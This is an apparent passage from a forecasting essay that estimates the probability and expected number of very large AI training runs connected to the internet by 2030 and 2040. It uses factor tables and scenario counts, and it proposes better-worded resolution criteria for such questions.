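The inputs below are judgements, and the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not published forecasts. Both use the strict reading, and "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

*Training.* Vladimir Nesov's essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates the size of the largest pretraining runs from the chips and memory that labs will have. It gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 (65 times GPT-4's compute) and 2 × 10^28 for 2028 (1,000 times). Growth at that pace would pass the 2-OOM line a few months after the 2026 model. The main reason for doubt is construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built the Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that clusters of that size more typically take one to two years and very large data centres take one to three. A three-year delay starting in late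 2026 would still leave a year for the run. The middle input is 97%.

*Connection.* By 2030 there should be dozens of models this large, so the table above applies and the middle input is 95%. The low input, 85%, suits someone who expects a serious accident followed by a coordinated response from governments.

The middle input for the chance that a council could establish that a model exceeds the compute threshold is 90%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative warns that the exact compute behind most frontier models is often proprietary, but a council would need good evidence for only one model. By 2030, a lab may also have so much hardware that nobody seriously doubts its flagship exceeds the threshold.

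| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result using the low value | Result using the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab trains the model | 90% | 97% | 99% | 77% | 85% |
| A developer connects it | 85% | 95% | 99% | 74% | 86% |
| The council can establish it | 70% | 90% | 98% | 65% | 90% |
| All three at once | | | | 54% | 96% |

Multiplying the middle inputs gives 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 83%. Each of the first three rows changes one factor and leaves the others at their middle values. The result is most sensitive to evidence, which changes it by about 26 percentage points, compared with 12 for connection and 8 for training. The chance that the event happens, whether or not anyone can show it, is 92%.

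Questions like this can also end without an answer. On 20 January 2025, Metaculus annulled its question about a US government finding, almost a year before the question was due to close. Forecasters whose scores depend on how a question is resolved should care about its rules for missing evidence at least as much as about chips.

### 5 OOMs by 2040

Training is much less certain here. Nesov's estimate for 2031 is 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, and the 5-OOM line is about nine times higher. If compute then grew 1.56-fold a year, a lab would reach the line around 2036. At 1.4-fold, it would be 2037 or 2038. These dates leave more time before 2040 than the path in *Slowdown After 2028*, which reaches the line in 2039 or 2040 at the slower rate. But Nesov also expects the 2031 model to have only about one-fifteenth of the unique text it could use, and labs may find that such a large run isn't worth paying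 for.

Long construction times matter less with a 2040 deadline, but a developer that needs five years to build the site and nine months for the run still has to commit by spring 2035. A middle input of 65% allows for slower spending, algorithms that make the run unnecessary, and legal limits on training itself.

The connection factor is better built from scenarios than guessed in one go. For a similar question about models copying themselves, the *Long list of AI questions* suggests adding up the probability of each scenario times the probability of the event in that scenario. The same can be done here:

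| Scenario in the years before 2040 | Chance | Chance of a connection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule binds every developer | 80% | 97% | 78% |
| Governments license these models one by one | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |
| A universal ban lasts until the deadline | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to about 85%. The 97% in the first row is lower than it would be for ten independent labs, because only one or two companies might have a model this large by 2040.

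| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result using the low value | Result using the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab trains the model | 35% | 65% | 90% | 27% | 69% |
| A developer connects it | 60% | 85% | 97% | 35% | 57% |
| The council can establish it | 70% | 90% | 98% | 39% | 54% |
| All three at once | | | | 15% | 86% |

The middle result is 50%. Training now has by far the largest effect, with a swing of about 42 points. Reaching either end of the 15% to 86% range would take three independent pieces of bad or good luck, so the range isn't a confidence interval. It does show that a confident answer either way needs a strong argument about spending in the 2030s.

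The loose reading raises the connection factor, since a lab that never sells the model might still let its staff use it on the web. Raising it from 85% to 95% would lift the result from 50% to 56%. Some of that gain would disappear if the lab did not disclose this use.

With rougher guesses for the remaining cells, the whole grid looks like this, again under the strict reading and with end-of-year deadlines.

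| | By end of 2025 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 OOMs | Under 1% | 83% | 93% |
| 5 OOMs | Under 1% | 2% | 50% |

The 95% in the top left is the earlier estimate for the three large models of 2025, and it drops to almost zero if "by 2025" means the start of the year.

### How often it will happen

Item 3 is settled by a single connection, so a forecaster who wants to know how common the practice will be has to estimate a number of models. The simplest estimate is

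expected connections = number of models above the line × share that developers connect

Scaling Epoch AI's projected model counts from 10^26 FLOP up to the 1-OOM line gives about 47 base models by the start of 2030 in its conservative scenario, 180 in its median scenario and 400 in its aggressive one. The 2025 cases suggest that about 70% of these models would be connected to the internet under the strict reading, and about 85% under the loose one.

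| Scenario | Base models above 1 OOM | Connected, strict (70%) | Connected, loose (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47 | 33 | 40 |
| Median | 180 | 126 | 153 |
| Aggressive | 400 | 280 | 340 |

For the 2-OOM line, the median scenario has about 75 models, of which 53 are connected under the strict reading and 64 under the loose one. All these figures assume that no ban takes effect first. A 5% chance of a ban early enough to stop every connection would lower the averages by only 5%, but it would add a 5% chance of no connections to the forecast.

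The share may not hold for four more years, because it comes from a few companies that sell chatbots and agents. By 2030, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute could be far from the largest, and many developers may train one for video, biology or a national language. Some of those models will never need the web. On the other hand, Epoch's projection leaves out models that labs use internally and never announce.

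People will also be able to confirm far fewer connections than happen. Epoch expected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but only three of the models discussed so far have an Epoch estimate that high. If the share with such estimates stayed at three in ten, a council that insisted on published estimates could confirm about 38 of the 126 connections in the median scenario.

#### One base model, many deployments

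There are far fewer base models than products. OpenAI and Microsoft put GPT-4 online through Bing, ChatGPT's browser and third-party plugins within about three months. A developer can also keep training the same base model and sell the result under a new name. Nesov thinks the pretraining run behind GPT-4o probably also produced o3 and later GPT-5.1. If he is right, GPT-4o and o3 are one base model in Epoch's sense, though they count as two of the sixteen models above.

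Suppose, for illustration, that each connected base model has four released versions and each version is used in three products with web access. The 126 base models in the median scenario would then result in about 1,500 deployments. Customers' own connections through an API could add far more, but they don't count toward item 3.

The law may count models in yet another way. According to Epoch AI, guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as a distinct one if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Training Grok 3 further with half its original compute would produce a new model under those guidelines, but Epoch's projection would still count one. A forecast of the number of cases has to define what counts as a case, because otherwise two people who agree about everything else can give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

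#### Why counts to 2040 are much weaker

Epoch AI calls its projection less reliable beyond 2030, and extending its three growth assumptions to 2040 shows why. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 68 to 310 notable new models a year, so the highest is less than five times the lowest. If the annual count keeps rising by 3 or 4 models a year in the conservative scenario, 18% in the median and 25% in the aggressive one, it reaches about 100, 850 and 2,900 in 2040. The highest is then 28 times the lowest, without counting uncertainty about how large the models are or how many are connected.

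The problem is worse for the 5-OOM line, because the count could plausibly be zero. On the conservative path, no lab trains such a model until 2046. On the median path, labs would have about five years to train more after the first. An average would match neither path, so it is better to give the 35% chance that no such model exists and, separately, a very wide range for the count if at least one does.

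By 2040, the individual model may no longer be a useful unit for counting cases. If a lab updates one model continually for years instead of starting new training runs, the number of models could stop growing while the amount of internet activity keeps rising.

### Common mistakes

The probability that at least one lab connects its largest model to the internet can be much higher than the probability that a typical lab does. If five developers each have a 70% chance of connecting their largest model and decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is 99.8%. It is easy to confuse the two questions and answer 70%.

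Another mistake is to count the same doubt twice. A treaty that caps training compute belongs in the training factor, and a law that forbids web access belongs in the connection factor. If a forecaster lowers both because "governments might step in", the answer for 5 OOMs could be far too low. Lowering the connection factor because companies are secretive causes the same problem, since secrecy only affects whether a council can establish the facts.

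Other forecasting questions are also hard to use here because their thresholds differ. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's estimate for the largest model of 2026, would be large enough to resolve RAND's question but would fall about a third short of the 2-OOM line.

Some people take "no known model" to mean that no model exists. In late 2026, that mistake would lead them to think training runs stopped growing with Grok 4 in July 2025.

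### Better questions

Longer wording could have prevented most of the arguments over item 3. Metaculus had an analyst, Will Aldred, develop part of Arb's list for its Future of AI series, and item 3 needs the same work. The three questions below separate issues that item 3 combines.

*Before 1 January 2031, will a developer release a model trained with at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP that can open live web pages?*

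- The threshold is a fixed number, so a revised estimate for GPT-4 can't change the answer.
- The developer's own figure settles the size. If there is none, Epoch's central estimate does, whatever its confidence label.
- The developer's documentation can show live access. So can a simple test in which two independent testers each put up a new page at an address that has never been public, ask the model to read it, and find the request in their server logs.
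- The developer must have built the browsing tool, and at least one outside organisation must be able to use it.
- If nobody has published a size by 1 July 2031, the question resolves no. That may be the wrong answer about the world, but forecasters can allow for it in advance.

*Before 1 January 2029, will a developer sell an agent that takes consequential actions on other companies' live websites without a person approving them?*

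- The action must change something outside the developer's systems, such as an order, a booking, a public post or a message to a stranger.
- After the first instruction, no person approves the action or has to watch the agent carry it out.
- This must be possible in the product's normal settings, and two independent testers must reproduce it on at least three unrelated sites.
- The underlying model must rank in the top ten on Epoch's capability index on its release day. This replaces compute, which no longer identifies the most capable models.
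- Accidents, break-ins and software written by customers don't count.

An agent already on sale may meet the conditions on the day this question opens, so whoever asks it should check existing agents first. If one does, a more informative question would be how many of the five largest developers sell such an agent by the deadline.

*Before 1 January 2030, will a developer keep a finished model off the internet for twelve months for safety reasons?*

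- The developer must say publicly that safety is the main reason, and must say so while the model is still offline.
- "Finished" means that post-training is complete, so an interrupted training run doesn't count.
- Neither customers nor staff may use the model with live web access during the twelve months.
- For at least six of those months, a competitor must be selling a connected model that scores as well or better on a public benchmark both companies have reported.

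A yes here would be rare and hard to verify, since outsiders have to trust the developer about what its staff are doing. But unlike a yes to item 3, it would show that a company gave up revenue for caution while a rival didn't.
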